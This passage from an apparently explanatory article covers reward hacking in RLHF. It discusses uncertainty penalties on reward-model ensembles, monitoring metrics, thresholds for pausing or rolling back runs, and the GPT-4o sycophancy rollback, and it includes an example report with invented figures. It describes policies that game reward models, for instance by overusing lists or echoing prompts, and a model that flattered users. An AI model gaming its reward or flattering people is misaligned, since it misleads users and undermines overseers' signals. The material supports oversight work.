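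In this example, the printed formula nearly removes the padded response's influence, as Pan and colleagues intend, but largely because it overstates the noise. With the correct conversion, the response keeps more than half of its original advantage. A developer who prefers the stronger discount should make it an explicit setting.

In both versions, the good response's reward is still below average, because UARM compares it with the unweighted mean of 9.0. Weighting each reward by the inverse of its noise variance would lower the mean to about 5.5, which is below the good response's reward. There is no evidence from a real training run for either UARM's weighting or this change.

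### How a penalized policy can still go wrong

A penalty based on disagreement can't correct for an error that all ensemble members share, such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on mathematics problems using rewards from several AI evaluators at once. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while the policy's true accuracy fell.

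Too much caution can penalize good responses, since the reward for a response in a new style may be uncertain only because the style is new. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which covers choosing among sampled responses, says the penalty must be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones, so that the penalized reward stays close to the true reward for good answers. Even a penalty that meets this condition puts good but atypical answers at a disadvantage.

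Distance from the starting model is an especially crude guide to when optimization should be limited. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to give lower scores to the responses that best-of-n selection picked, while still fitting the human preferences. Selecting with this model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained on it without a KL penalty still wrote good summaries after moving far from the starting model, a move that a strong KL penalty would have prevented.

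*RLNVR* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which penalties for repetition, echoing and low diversity added up to more than the typical reward. The policy learned to avoid creative text and began to echo its prompts, even though the penalties were partly meant to prevent echoing. Cutting the penalties by 60% to 75% restored the balance. These penalties did not measure uncertainty, but an uncertainty penalty that outweighs the reward could also push a policy toward bland, familiar text.

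Penalizing rater disagreement may also teach a policy to avoid subjects on which people hold different views, even if the reward model has learned those views accurately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes lowering the reward both where ensemble members disagree and where raters do. UARM's intervals also widen when raters disagree. If an overseer doesn't want the policy to avoid these subjects, the penalty should use only epistemic uncertainty.

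Penalizing uncertainty also steers the policy away from the responses whose labels would be most informative. Some methods therefore add a bonus for rarely visited responses while collecting data. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that earlier bonuses can fail to steer the policy toward those responses. A developer can train the policy with a penalty and still collect informative labels by sending some uncertain responses to raters.

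### What an overseer can set and monitor

The main setting is the penalty strength, λ. One way to choose it without further policy training is to sample perhaps 16 responses per prompt from the current policy, select the best one under each of several values of λ, including zero, and have people compare the selected responses. A larger λ is worth using only if raters prefer the responses it selects. A value that works for best-of-16 may still be too weak for a long training run.

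During a training run, the most useful measure is the share of the reward gain that comes from responses whose reward is uncertain. On a fixed set of prompts, the developer pairs each current response with one from an earlier version of the model, then calculates the mean score difference (the gain) and its spread across the ensemble of reward models. A pair counts as uncertain if its spread exceeds a threshold, such as the level that 5% of pairs from the starting model exceed. The share is the total gain on uncertain pairs divided by the total gain on all pairs. It can exceed 100% if the total gain on the other pairs is negative, so the report should also show the gains themselves.

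The ensemble used for monitoring, like detectors of unfamiliar responses, should not contribute to the reward. The overseer also needs raters to compare current and earlier responses to random prompts without knowing which is which.

How often to check for reward hacking depends partly on budget, but a previous run doesn't reliably predict when it will start. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that reward hacking in coding tasks began at substantially different times even in repeated runs of the same training recipe. Their simulator uses smaller runs to forecast the distribution of onset times. They used it to find orderings of the training tasks that allowed 96.6% more training before hacking began.

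### Conditions for pausing, relabelling and rolling back

The overseer should fix the conditions before the run, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. These thresholds are examples, not established standards:

| Action | Condition | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Uncertain pairs supply more than half of the reward gain since the last check | Have raters compare the two versions |
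| Relabel | Raters disagree with the reward model on current pairs clearly more often than on its original test set | Add labels on current responses and retrain the reward model |
| Roll back | The 95% interval for raters' preference for the current version lies entirely below 50% | Return to the last version that passed |

Another option is to stop optimizing after scores decline several times in a row. *EvalStop* (2026) applies this rule to scores from an independent evaluation and keeps the best earlier version. It wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, though this was in a simulation with synthetic training curves. The rule is less reliable once quality levels off. If quality is constant and scores change only because of measurement noise, a run with 20 checks has about a 47% chance of three consecutive declines. It is safer to decide whether to discard work by comparing the current version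 directly with the best earlier one on fresh prompts.

Relabelling can correct the reward model's errors, which a policy would probably find again if it were rolled back to an earlier version and trained on the same reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle of labelling, reward modelling and policy training four times, with a larger reward model in place of raters. The first policy's true reward became negative at high KL divergence, while that of later policies stayed positive. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

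Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round of training from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's final version often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a newly trained reward model. Their policy had only 410 million parameters, so larger models may recover more easily. Until someone shows that they do, an overseer should resume from the original model or from a version that passed a human check.

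Developers sometimes have to roll back a model after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. According to The Decoder, the usual evaluations and small user tests found no problem, but some experts had been uneasy about the model's style. None of the tests targeted sycophancy. Conditions for pausing a run should therefore include unexplained concerns from experienced reviewers, even when every score looks good.

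### A run-level report

A report for an overseer could look like this. The figures are invented, and each column compares the later version of the policy with the earlier one on the same 2,000 prompts. Raters compared the versions on a random 400 of those prompts. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Reading | Step 1,000 to 2,000 | Step 2,000 to 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in mean reward | 0.50 | 0.40 |
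| Gain after the variance penalty (λ = 0.2) | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Pairs that are uncertain | 9% | 25% |
| Share of the reward gain from uncertain pairs | 18% | 81% |
| Raters prefer the later version, all pairs | 58% (53–63%) | 44% (39–49%) |
| Raters prefer the later version, uncertain pairs | 56% (39–72%) | 32% (23–41%) |
| Raters prefer the later version, other pairs | 58% (53–63%) | 48% (42–54%) |
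| Responses written as lists, later version | 12% | 31% |

> We recommend stopping at step 3,000 and returning to step 2,000. Most of the recent reward gain comes from responses on which the reward models disagree, and in those cases raters prefer the older responses. Before training resumes, we recommend labeling 1,000 pairs of current responses, including pairs on which the reward models agree, and retraining the reward models on the old and new labels together.

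The penalized reward still rose by 0.30 in the second period, so an overseer who saw only that figure would have let the run continue. The share of the gain from uncertain pairs gives the first warning and requires no labels. Because uncertain gains can be real, the overseer needs the raters' comparisons to justify the rollback.

The last two rows cover what the ensemble may have missed. On pairs without unusual disagreement, the reward rose by an average of 0.10, but raters saw no clear improvement. Lists became much more common in the same period, so reviewers should try the paragraph rewrites described earlier on some of these lists, in case all the reward models overrate the format.

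Retraining will also change the spread of the ensemble's scores. Before the run continues, the developer has to choose λ and the uncertainty threshold again, using labels held out from the retraining.
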